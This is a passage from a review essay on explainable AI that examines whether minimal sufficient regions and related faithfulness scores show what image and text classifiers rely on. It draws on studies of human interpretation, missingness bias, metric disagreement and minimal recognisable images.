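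Miller also reports an argument that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. Suppose a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is then the better explanation, even if we know which mutation the beetle has, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. By this standard the beak and eye are a poor explanation of the toy bird model's output, since the wing and tail would also have been enough. Sufficiency does count in a cause's favour when nothing else would have been sufficient. This condition fails for some real pictures, which Shitole and colleagues found to have several minimal sufficient regions.

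The most direct evidence on length comes from two experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, who recruited 600 people online. Participants saw rules about aliens that supposedly came from a machine-learning system, and checked whether a recommendation followed from them. One experiment used rules about which foods an alien wants in which weather, and the other used symptoms and medicines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the response time in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medical one, and it lowered people's ratings of the explanation. Length affected accuracy less consistently, although accuracy did fall significantly with length in the medical version.

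Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and added two tasks, predicting the system's recommendation and judging whether a change in the situation would alter the answer. An extra line now added about one second to response time, and people again found longer explanations harder to use. No change to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants in both experiments were told to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty would probably show up as extra time.

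These results suggest that people process shorter explanations faster. But even the shortest rule sets contained everything needed to answer the question, so the results don't show whether an explanation gets worse when shortening it removes information. A heatmap that shrinks from four bird parts to two does lose information about the model. It is also unclear how a result about lines of text applies to percentages of a picture, which people don't read line by line.

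In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, new concepts slowed participants more than length did. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds, and participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out inside longer lines than when a separate line defined it. If something similar holds for pictures, the number of separate things a person has to identify may matter more than the marked area, so one large wing could be easier to take in than three small specks.

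*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) measured how easily people could apply explanations of different lengths and how useful these were for predicting a model's output. Participants picked out which concepts from a list appeared in a picture, and the experimenters calculated which model output those choices implied. People recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32. But their choices implied the right output 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 64% with 32, so the shorter list was easier to apply without being more useful for prediction. Most people also didn't want the shortest list. When offered a choice from 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32.

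Recent technical work nevertheless treats premise 3 as a design rule. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that explains image classifiers through concepts such as a rabbit's fur or head. One of its two requirements for an explanation is "low complexity", on the grounds that "sparse and focused explanations are easier for users to comprehend and reason about". It measures this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every concept is equally important and, with ten concepts, 0.9 if one has all the importance. The passage gives a reference for the index but none for the claim about users. The index also doesn't measure whether anyone can tell what the dominant concept is.

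### The case against showing less

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's soundness from its completeness. An explanation is *sound* to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system. A minimal sufficient region resembles a sound but incomplete explanation, because the heatmap may omit other parts of the input that would also have been sufficient.

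They gave 17 people songs from a working music recommender, along with paper explanations of each choice. The system found listeners with similar taste to select artists, then used 100 decision trees to select songs by features such as tempo and loudness. There were four versions of the explanations:

| Soundness | Completeness | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Samples of the real trees, 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and an overview of the process |
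| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree, 10 similar listeners and the system's confidence |
| High | Low | Samples of the real trees and 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A tree with a single feature, 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and an overview |

Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the system from the number of correct ones. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best, but most people given it scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest explanations. Those with sound but incomplete explanations were among the lowest scorers.

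The experiment can serve only as a warning, because each group had just four or five people. The sound but incomplete version also included the complicated trees and left out the overview that might have made sense of them, so its poor results may have come as much from difficult material as from missing material. Still, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all of them had a full list of its inputs. People given any explanation that leaves out part of a system's reasoning may well make up the missing part.

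Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between understandability and completeness. A classifier's full set of parameters is a complete explanation that nobody could understand, while a drastic simplification is easy to understand but may be misleading. The researchers expect the most useful explanations to lie between these extremes. Dabkowski and Gal's score has no such middle point, because it keeps improving as the crop shrinks to 5% of the picture, as long as the model's confidence holds. The smallest sufficient region might be the most useful size for people, but the score can't show whether it is.

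Part of the trade-off may come from showing everything at once. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a study of explanations of an AI system's training data, users found summaries comfortable, but this did not mean the summaries were adequate. Showing all the detail at once didn't consistently help people criticise the data better than summaries did. When people could open the same detail step by step, they took in more of it and reported about as much mental effort as those with summaries. A heatmap could similarly start with a small sufficient region and let the user add others.

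### What readers think a highlight is for

The effect of shrinking a region also depends on how people interpret the marks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that readers assume an intention behind a highlight, much as they would if a person had underlined the words. They describe two likely interpretations:

- *Summary*: the marked words contain everything that informed the decision.
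- *Evidence*: the decision came first and the marked words support it, though other words may have mattered too.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a mixed product review of a book holder, which a fictional model labels as positive. One highlight marks only the word "nice", while another marks enough of the review to serve as a summary. They consider the single word easier to understand but far less useful, because a user who doubts that the product's sturdiness affected the decision can't check this from "nice" alone.

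A search for a minimal sufficient region starts from the model's answer, so it justifies only the evidence interpretation, but readers can't see this from the heatmap. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about shrinking:

- Someone who sees a summary will conclude that every unmarked part was irrelevant. The smaller the region, the more parts this person may wrongly dismiss. With only the beak and eye marked, they would expect the toy bird model to fail when the head is hidden.
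- Someone who sees evidence learns that the marked part is enough. That remains true as the region shrinks to its minimum, and it rules nothing out about the other parts. The danger is that the evidence becomes trivial, as with "nice".

If this account is right, a caption saying that other regions may also be sufficient could prevent some of the harm. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate their argument with examples and tests of models, but they do not test how readers interpret highlights.

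Their own proposal also looks for something small, but it starts from the user's question. The user names the answer they expected and marks the words they think support it. A program then finds the shortest extension of those words that restores the model's actual answer. In an example from an automated version of this procedure, a model had labelled a news story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology when the correct label was business. The model gave the correct label without the headline, but adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error. A single word is informative here because the user knows which alternative it rules out. This fits the research on how people choose causes.

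### Comparing a heatmap with one's own drawing

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account precise enough to calculate with. They propose that people start by expecting a classifier to answer as they would themselves. People then compare its heatmap with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose drawing matches better. For each class c:

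P(c after seeing the heatmap) ∝ P(c before) × exp(−λ(1 − S))

S = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the heatmap's weight at pixel i, and dᵢ is the weight in the person's own drawing for class c. S is the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The number λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against a class.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, 59 of which the image classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Participants, 46 with heatmaps and 41 without, chose which of two labels the classifier had given each picture. Other people drew the regions they thought important for each label. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions from about 33% to 47% when the classifier was wrong, and lowered it from about 86% to 83% when it was right. The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants'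 performance across pictures. Much of that correlation probably comes from people's initial expectations, which the theory takes from the group without heatmaps, but the full theory predicted significantly better than those expectations alone.

The effect of shrinking the region can be calculated from the formula. One of the trials offered the labels "quill" and "toaster". Suppose a person's drawings for the two labels each cover 20% of the picture and don't overlap, and the person starts out undecided. Every pixel is either marked or unmarked, and λ is set to 2 for illustration.

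| What the heatmap marks | Area | Similarity to quill drawing | Similarity to toaster drawing | Person's probability for "quill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 40% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| The whole quill | 20% | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| Part of the quill | 5% | 0.50 | 0 | 73% |
| A speck of the quill | 1% | 0.22 | 0 | 61% |

Shrinking the region helps at first, because it removes the part that matched the wrong answer. Once the region is smaller than the person's own drawing, shrinking it further makes the heatmap less persuasive, even if the classifier is as confident when shown only the speck as when shown the whole quill. The best size therefore depends on what the person would have drawn, which a minimal-region score does not measure. The experiment did not vary the size of the regions, so this prediction is untested. Yang and colleagues accept that people generally prefer sparse explanations,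 but they call it a mistake to consider only sparsity, partly because this ignores how people draw conclusions from what they see.

The formula can't account for the effect of regions outside both drawings. If someone would draw around the animal for both "wolf" and "husky", a heatmap on the snow has a similarity of 0 to each drawing at any size, so the formula predicts that it won't change the person's mind. Yet most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment picked up on the snow. They could look for a pattern across several predictions, while the formula describes a guess about one picture.

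## Does a good score show what the model relied on?

The first premise of the argument for minimal regions is that the model relied on the region with the good score. A score can support this only indirectly. The model produced its original output from the whole input, but the score measures its response when part of that input is hidden. Hiding part of the input may affect the model in ways unrelated to the original output.

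### Hiding part of an input adds evidence of its own

To remove pixels from a picture, a program has to replace them with something, such as black, grey or a blurred copy, or else crop the picture and stretch the crop. Deleting words from a sentence leaves a fragment. Most models are trained on few such inputs, and these inputs can shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction. Researchers call this *missingness bias*.

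*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly labelled a complete brain scan "tumor". When the researchers blacked out patches that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, its errors also tended toward "healthy", even when the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, were not blacked out.

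This would distort a minimal-region score in both directions. A region containing the whole tumour could fail the test because the black patches push the model towards "healthy". On a healthy scan, almost any region could pass for the same reason.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model outputs each class before and after masking. If p is a class's share of the outputs on complete inputs and q its share on masked ones, then:

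Missingness bias = Σ q × ln(q/p)

Suppose a model labels 50% of the complete scans and 90% of the masked scans as healthy. The bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A bias of 0 means the shares did not change, but masking could still be harmful if equal numbers of scans switched in each direction.

The fill-in also affects how large a sufficient region needs to be. When Shitole and colleagues filled the hidden patches with a heavy blur instead of black, more pictures had a sufficient region at any given size. They suspect that black patches create false edges, which lower the classifier's confidence. But a blur preserves rough colours and shapes from the hidden area, and the classifier may be using those too.

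*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared two ways of hiding words in text. It tested seven open language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each text, it kept the 20% of words or word pieces with the highest heatmap weights and checked how well these preserved the model's output, then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The *win rate* is the percentage of random selections that the heatmap's selection beats, so an uninformative heatmap should score about 50%.

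Words were hidden either by deleting them or by *retrieval infill*, which replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that would reveal the answer. In a worked example, a model labels "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a confidence of 0.78, and the heatmap marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", with a confidence of 0.72 and a win rate of 92%. Infill gives "gorgeous a seductive an", with a confidence of 0.61 and a win rate of 68%.

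The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Heatmaps based on the model's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. In the full results for attention heatmaps, deletion was ahead in 14 of the 21 short-text settings and by at least 8 points in only six. The median difference was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. A caption in the paper gives deletion's lead as 8 to 44 points on most short-text settings, but it describes selected examples.

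Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. By that standard, changing the fill-in reversed the conclusion in 5 of 28 settings. The choice usually doesn't change the conclusion, but researchers can't tell whether it does in their case without trying more than one fill-in.

### When an empty region is sufficient

Suppose the toy bird model outputs "no bird" whenever it finds neither of its two pairs of parts. It then outputs "no bird" for both a picture of a sofa and a blank picture. The smallest sufficient region of the sofa picture is therefore empty, and a heatmap that marks nothing gets a perfect sufficiency score. The model outputs "no bird" because the bird parts are absent, and a heatmap can't show that by marking any region of the sofa.

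Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found this problem in a dataset of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as personal attacks or harmless. People had also highlighted the evidence for each label, but usually highlighted little or nothing in harmless comments. The model predicted "no attack" by default, even when it received no text. One harmless comment scored 0.971 for sufficiency, where 1 is best, and 0 for comprehensiveness.

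Their correction treats the model's confidence on an empty input as the zero point:

Normalised sufficiency = (confidence in the region − confidence in an empty input) / (confidence in the full input − confidence in an empty input)

Confidence here means the model's confidence in its original answer. If that is 0.98 on the full comment and 0.95 on an empty one, an empty region gets a corrected score of 0, and a region with a confidence of 0.96 gets 0.33. The uncorrected ERASER formula would have given that region 0.02, which looks almost perfect because lower is better in that formula. After the correction, the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input.

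The correction is least precise in the cases that most need it. In the example, the denominator is 0.03, so a change of 0.01 in the model's confidence shifts the normalised score by a third of its range.

Carton and colleagues also warn against comparing sufficiency between models. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was the most accurate of the four they tested, but in five of six datasets the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler statistical models. The sufficiency scores also kept fluctuating during RoBERTa's training after its accuracy had levelled off. A score can therefore improve because the model changed, even if the explanations stayed the same.

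### Several regions can be enough

A picture may contain more than one sufficient region even when the model's default output plays no part. Shitole and colleagues give two conflicting counts. By the lower one, 18% of pictures have at least two sufficient regions that share no patches, and 31% have at least two if the regions may share one patch. A narrower search found fewer, so the count depends partly on how broad the search is.

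For example, they show three different regions in a photograph of a goldfinch, each of which is enough for the classifier to identify the bird. Because a heatmap of one region leaves out the others, they designed a diagram that shows several together and tested it with users.

Parts of a real picture can also depend on each other, as the toy bird's beak and eye do. The same classifier mistook a seaside scene for a shopping cart because of a fence. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" 52% confidence. Adding its reflection raised this to more than 83%, but the reflection was not enough without the fence.

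A more basic problem is that two models can give the same outputs while relying on different parts of a picture. The original toy bird model checks for both pairs of parts every time. Suppose a second version looks for the wing and tail first, and checks for the beak and eye only if it doesn't find them. Both versions give the same output for every possible picture, so any score based only on inputs and outputs will be identical for them. But when a picture contains all four parts, the second version never checks the beak and eye, which are the smallest sufficient region. The score correctly shows that the beak and eye would have been enough, but it doesn't show whether the model used them.

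Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that ICE tests only *behavioural* faithfulness, meaning whether the marked words affect the output, and that testing *mechanistic* faithfulness would require examining the model's internal workings.

### Methods that optimise the score

Shitole and colleagues' direct search found small sufficient regions for many more pictures than Grad-CAM and another established heatmap method did. Using this comparison to argue that the search is more faithful would be circular, because the score rewards high confidence from few patches, and the search chooses patches by testing the classifier's confidence, which Grad-CAM does not do. The result still shows that small sufficient regions exist and that the search is good at finding them.

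The same caution applies to LAX and LiMA, which also optimise what their scores reward. A good result on a score the method did not optimise is stronger evidence of what the model relied on.

A search also has many chances to find a region that works by accident. Shitole and colleagues' widest search could test up to 225 candidates for each patch it added, or about 2,000 by the time a region had ten patches. Each candidate shows some patches of the photograph with black squares in place of the rest, and the search keeps the candidates that get the highest confidence from the classifier. Some may score highly because of a quirk in how the classifier handles black squares. Retesting the chosen region with a different fill in place of the black would help detect this.

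Circularity can also be partial. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that classify scanned documents, label their contents or answer questions about them. Occlusion, which hides one window of the input at a time and records how the output changes, was one of the best methods for faithfulness. The faithfulness scores also hide parts of the input, and they used the same fill-ins as the attribution methods. This overlap favours Occlusion, but it can't fully explain the results, because the model's raw attention weights also ranked near the top, and computing them involves hiding nothing.

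### How far faithfulness scores disagree

If several different scores ranked the same heatmaps highly, each score would be more believable. Saifullah and colleagues checked this by ranking the attribution methods on each score and correlating the rankings across eight datasets and four models. The sufficiency rankings correlated strongly with those from four other scores, including *faithfulness correlation*, which tests whether hiding features with a larger total weight causes a larger drop in the output. The shared fill-ins may partly explain this agreement, since an artefact that affects one score could affect the others in the same way.

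Two scores agreed with none of the others. *Infidelity* measures how badly the weights predict changes in the output when the input is disturbed. It gave almost every method nearly the same value, so it could barely rank them. *Monotonicity* gives only a pass or a fail, and nearly every heatmap failed. Both scores were uninformative in this setting, so they don't contradict the others.

Infidelity did better in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. With the dataset, model and data split held fixed, the paper's new score had a rank correlation of 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with faithfulness correlation. But according to the review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations when they tested heatmap scores, and the method that one score ranked highest often came last on another. The extent of disagreement varies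 with the scores and the setting, so no single figure describes it.

Scores can disagree even without noise or artefacts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this using an artificial model with four input features. The table shows three heatmaps for the same output, with the results rescaled so that the model's confidence on the full input is 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each heatmap's top two features. Infidelity compares all four weights with the drop in confidence when each feature is removed separately.

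| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each heatmap is the best on one score. The weights in the first heatmap exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, but the model's confidence is only 0.05 when it is given just that heatmap's top two features. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real models.

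Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because a heatmap has no fixed meaning. A reader might take it to mean that the marked features are enough to produce the output, that the output depends on them, or that the weights predict how much the output would change if the features changed. Each interpretation needs its own test, and the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

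They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, stating the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A common method divides the joint effect equally, giving each linked factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent enquiries. Yet correcting either linked factor would lower the risk score by 4, so a notice naming those factors would be more useful to an applicant looking for an error worth correcting.

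Asking people which heatmaps look right doesn't resolve the disagreement. For three models on e-SNLI, with two attribution methods each, Basu and Chakraborty correlated the win rate with how much the top-weighted words overlapped with words that people had marked as evidence. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04. The samples were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, but a weaker one is still possible. On this dataset, at least, a heatmap's plausibility barely predicted its faithfulness as ICE measures it.

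### How well the proposed remedies work

Researchers who defend tests that hide parts of the input have several ways to improve them. One is to retrain the model on inputs with parts hidden, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Of the remedies Sridhar and colleagues compared, retraining reduced missingness bias the most on the brain scans. Carton and colleagues found that, in four of six datasets, RoBERTa classified highlighted passages more accurately when it was trained on highlighted passages than when it was trained on full texts. The passages therefore probably seemed insufficient partly because the model had not been trained on such inputs.

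But retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different features. Suppose a bird classifier relies only on the beak and eye. If researchers remove these from every training picture and retrain it, the new classifier can learn to use the wing and tail instead. Its accuracy might hardly fall, which would wrongly suggest that the beak and eye had not mattered to the original. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar objection to F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. They say the method tests how the model would behave if it had learned to handle those inputs, while someone auditing a deployed system needs to know how the existing model behaves.

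Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes less computation than retraining and adjusts the model's output without changing the model itself. MCal multiplies the model's raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It learns these numbers from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the masked input gets the same answer as the complete one. This often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. Explanations of the corrected model also got better sufficiency scores on the brain scans, but some of that improvement is to be expected, because MCal learns to restore the original answer when parts of the input are missing, and sufficiency measures how well the model keeps that answer.

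More natural fill-ins avoid changing the model, but they are only relatively natural. For example, "Gorgeous a seductive an" consists of real words but isn't grammatical English. Borrowed words can also add new evidence about the answer. Basu and Chakraborty found words that could reveal the answer in 3.7% of 490 filled-in texts, though these had no statistically significant effect on the win rate.

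A score is more convincing when different ways of removing words give similar results. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the attention heatmaps had a win rate of 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which method is used. Four obviously poor heatmaps, which ignored the words expressing an opinion and mostly marked the word "a", had a win rate of 0% with both methods.

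Comparing a heatmap with random selections of the same size helps with both damage and default outputs, because the random selections leave just as much of the input hidden and benefit from the same default. With deletion, the heatmaps in 18 of Basu and Chakraborty's 56 English settings had win rates below 50%. Several were within a point or two of 50% and may be no better than chance, but others were far lower. Raw sufficiency scores would not have shown this.

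The same problem appeared in tests that removed steps from language models' written reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.86, but the win rate was only 20%, so removing random steps usually did at least as much damage as removing the selected ones.

Random selections are a weaker test for pictures if the selections are scattered patches, because these break up shapes and so give a compact region an advantage wherever it is. Dabkowski and Gal's centred box is a harder baseline to beat because it is compact too. Random selections also don't solve the problem of circularity. A region that a search picked from 2,000 candidates should beat most random ones whether or not it reveals anything about the original output. A fairer comparison would give the random method 2,000 attempts as well.

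Another remedy is to require a region to be both sufficient and necessary. This rules out the beak and eye in the toy bird picture, because the model still outputs "bird" without them. The smallest region that passes both tests is the beak, eye and tail, which cover 10% of the picture. The model outputs "bird" when given only these parts, but not when they are removed and only the wing is left. This region is still misleading because it includes the tail without the wing, although the tail counts only when the wing is there too. A region can therefore pass both tests without showing how the parts work together.

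A method by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, avoids hiding anything. It looks for a rule that describes a set of real inputs, and multiplies two shares:

Score = share of inputs that fit the rule and get the output × share of inputs that don't fit the rule and don't get the output

Each share is a proportion of its own group, so a perfect rule scores 1. The toy bird model outputs "bird" for every picture that fits the rule "beak and eye visible". Suppose 30% of the other pictures show a wing and a tail. The model also outputs "bird" for these, so the rule scores 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The rule "beak and eye visible, or wing and tail visible" scores 1. The score now drops when a rule leaves out the second way of recognising a bird.

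The result is a rule about many inputs, so it doesn't directly show which patches mattered in one picture. Features of real inputs are also often correlated. In the photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues used to train their biased classifier, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On such pictures, the rule "shows a wolf" could get a perfect score for a classifier that responds only to snow. Finding out whether the classifier responds to the wolf or the snow would require pictures of wolves without snow. If none exist, someone has to edit the snow out and choose what to put in its place.

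## Can people recognise what a minimal sufficient region shows?

The second premise of the argument for minimal regions is that a person can recognise what the region shows. Dabkowski and Gal's barely recognisable piece of a seal suggests that a classifier's confidence doesn't guarantee this. Vision researchers have measured how small a picture can get before people stop recognising it. Other researchers have shown people the pieces of text and image that were enough for a model to make its prediction.

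### The smallest pictures people can recognise

In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) showed people online pieces of ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object. When at least half of the viewers recognised a piece, the researchers made five slightly reduced versions by cropping it or lowering its resolution, and showed those to new viewers. A piece counted as a *minimal image* if it reached this 50% mark but none of its five reduced versions did. About 14,000 people viewed 3,553 pieces in total. Each person saw only one piece of each picture, so nobody could recognise a piece by remembering a larger one.

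A minimal image is in effect a minimal sufficient region for people. As with classifiers, one picture can have several. Ullman's lecture slides, *Minimal Images Class*, give an average of 16.9 minimal images per object class.

The share of viewers who recognised a minimal image was, on average, 57 percentage points higher than the share who recognised the least recognisable of its reduced versions. In one pair from the slides, 93% of viewers recognised the minimal image and 3% recognised the reduced version.

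This is a problem for scores that reward small regions. Shortening each side of a square crop by a fifth, about the size of one step in this experiment, reduces its area by 36%. If the classifier's confidence holds and the crop stays above the 5% floor, Dabkowski and Gal's score improves by 0.45, about three times the average difference between their trained masks and the gradient heatmaps. The score would improve by the same amount even if the trim made the picture unrecognisable to a person, which it could.

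### Do machines show the same drop?

Ullman and colleagues also tested five computer-vision systems of the time, including a neural network, on people's minimal images. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, recognition of these crops dropped by 71 points for people and 14 for machines. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

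But they had chosen these crops because people could only just recognise them, and a machine's threshold might lie elsewhere. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for that threshold in three ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, Inception and ResNet. They classified every possible square crop of a given size and noted where a tiny change made a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right. Such places were common. Among crops a fifth as wide as the image, making the crop two pixels narrower could change whether ResNet was right in almost 8% of cases.

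They then showed 40 of these pairs to people, with a different group of 20 seeing each crop in a pair. The classifiers' confidence differed by an average of 56 points within a pair, but people's success rate differed by only 14.5 points. In six of Ullman's original pictures, the locations of human and classifier minimal images overlapped by less than 6%. In a picture of an eagle, people's minimal images centred on the head and wing, while the classifier's contained mostly background.

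*Five points to check* then repeated Ullman's shrinking procedure with a neural network, BagNet-33, instead of human viewers, and used the network's responses to choose which crop to shrink next. At the minimum, the network's confidence fell by an average of 99 percentage points on Ullman's original pictures. For a picture of glasses, it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002.

The figures for people and machines aren't quite comparable, because one is a share of viewers and the other is a single network's confidence, which is often close to 0 or 1 anyway. Still, the sharp drop clearly occurs in machines too. People and machines differ in which crops they can only just recognise, so a crop at the limit of what a machine can recognise may be well beyond what a person could.

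### The smallest patches a classifier needs

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, looked for the smallest square patch from which a neural network could classify a picture. They used greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and tree, and trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes. Each network had to find a picture's most informative patch and classify the picture from it. With patches of 12 by 12 pixels, about 14% of the area, the network correctly classified at least half the pictures in every class.

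They describe the smallest patches as "usually unrecognizable by humans". This is their own judgement from looking at the patches. It is plausible, given how little detail such patches contain, but they report no experiment with viewers and therefore no error rate.

Their explanation is that the network had only ten answers to choose from, whereas Ullman's viewers could name any object. A wheel is enough to identify a car if the alternatives are classes such as frogs and trees. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum had met this problem earlier with a standard set of classes that included both cars and trucks. Small patches from the two classes often looked alike, and the network tended to favour one class at the expense of the other, so they replaced the overlapping classes. A minimal sufficient region therefore depends on the list of possible answers as well as on the picture, and a person looking at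 the region may not know the list.

Small patches can also be enough on images other than tiny photographs. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* estimates that even for sketches, which have little texture, the features convolutional networks need span at most about 4% to 5% of the image.

### Asking people to answer from what is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this with people, using text, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their procedure, *input reduction*, repeatedly removes a word that matters little to the model's confidence and stops before the model's answer changes. To find the shortest possible result, it considers several of the least important words as candidates for removal at each step.

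They applied it to three tasks, with small models that predate today's large language models:

- answering a question about a paragraph
- answering a question about a picture
- deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither

The program shortened only the question or the second sentence, and left the paragraph, picture or first sentence unchanged. On average, about two words remained. In one example, the paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor, and the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The program reduced the question to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

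Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers answered from the full text and another from the shortened text. The models also answered correctly from the shortened text in every case. Other workers saw the original with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random, and chose the shortened version they preferred.

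| Task | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, shortened text | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 81% | 32% | 54% |
| Question about a picture | 76% | 41% | 62% |
| Second sentence follows | 76% | 28% | 42% |
| Second sentence contradicts | 76% | 61% | 50% |
| Neither | 55% | 53% | 51% |

(For the paragraph task, accuracy means overlap with the correct answer.)

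Feng and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the shortened texts lack the information to support any answer. Averaged over the three sentence relations, people were right 47% of the time, compared with 33% for even guessing. Some of that difference may come from people's guessing habits, since they did worse than chance when the second sentence followed from the first and much better when it contradicted it. In the picture task, someone who sees "flower?" beside a yellow flower can guess what the question was. Still, the drop in accuracy is large in most rows, and the last column may be stronger evidence against minimal regions. Except in the picture task, people showed little preference between the words that were enough for the model and words kept at random.

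Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. In another example, a paragraph states where two American football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. The program removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. The model had never been trained to be unsure about incomplete questions, so the program could keep deleting words.

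They therefore trained the models further, rewarding them for being uncertain about the shortened texts. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. When they ran input reduction again, the Tesla question was shortened to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. The average length of a shortened question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's accuracy on these questions rose from 32% to 52%. In the picture task, people's accuracy rose from 41% to 52%. Their gains on the sentence task were small, and their accuracy on the "neither" cases fell by two points.

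A score that rewards short regions would rate this as worse, because the model now needs more than twice as many words to give the same answer. Longer texts are easier to answer from, but length doesn't fully explain the result. In the paragraph task, the share of people who preferred input reduction to random deletion of the same length also rose, from 54% to 63%.

### Fifty-one pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with pictures. They used CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels and belong to ten classes. A program hid each picture's pixels one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least. The researchers kept the last 5%, about 51 pixels, and filled the rest with a uniform value.

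Three kinds of neural network, trained only on complete pictures, classified 92% to 95% of these reduced pictures correctly, almost as many as with the full pictures. Their average confidence was slightly higher than with the full pictures. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, they were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

Four people then classified remnants of 100 pictures that the networks had got right with at least 99% confidence. They saw the versions with 5% of the pixels first, then those with 30% and 50%, so that they couldn't rely on having seen a fuller version of the same picture. Their average accuracy on the 5% versions was 19.2%. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did better than guessing because of colour, since blue pixels make an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely. By an earlier estimate, people classify about 94% of complete CIFAR-10 pictures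 correctly.

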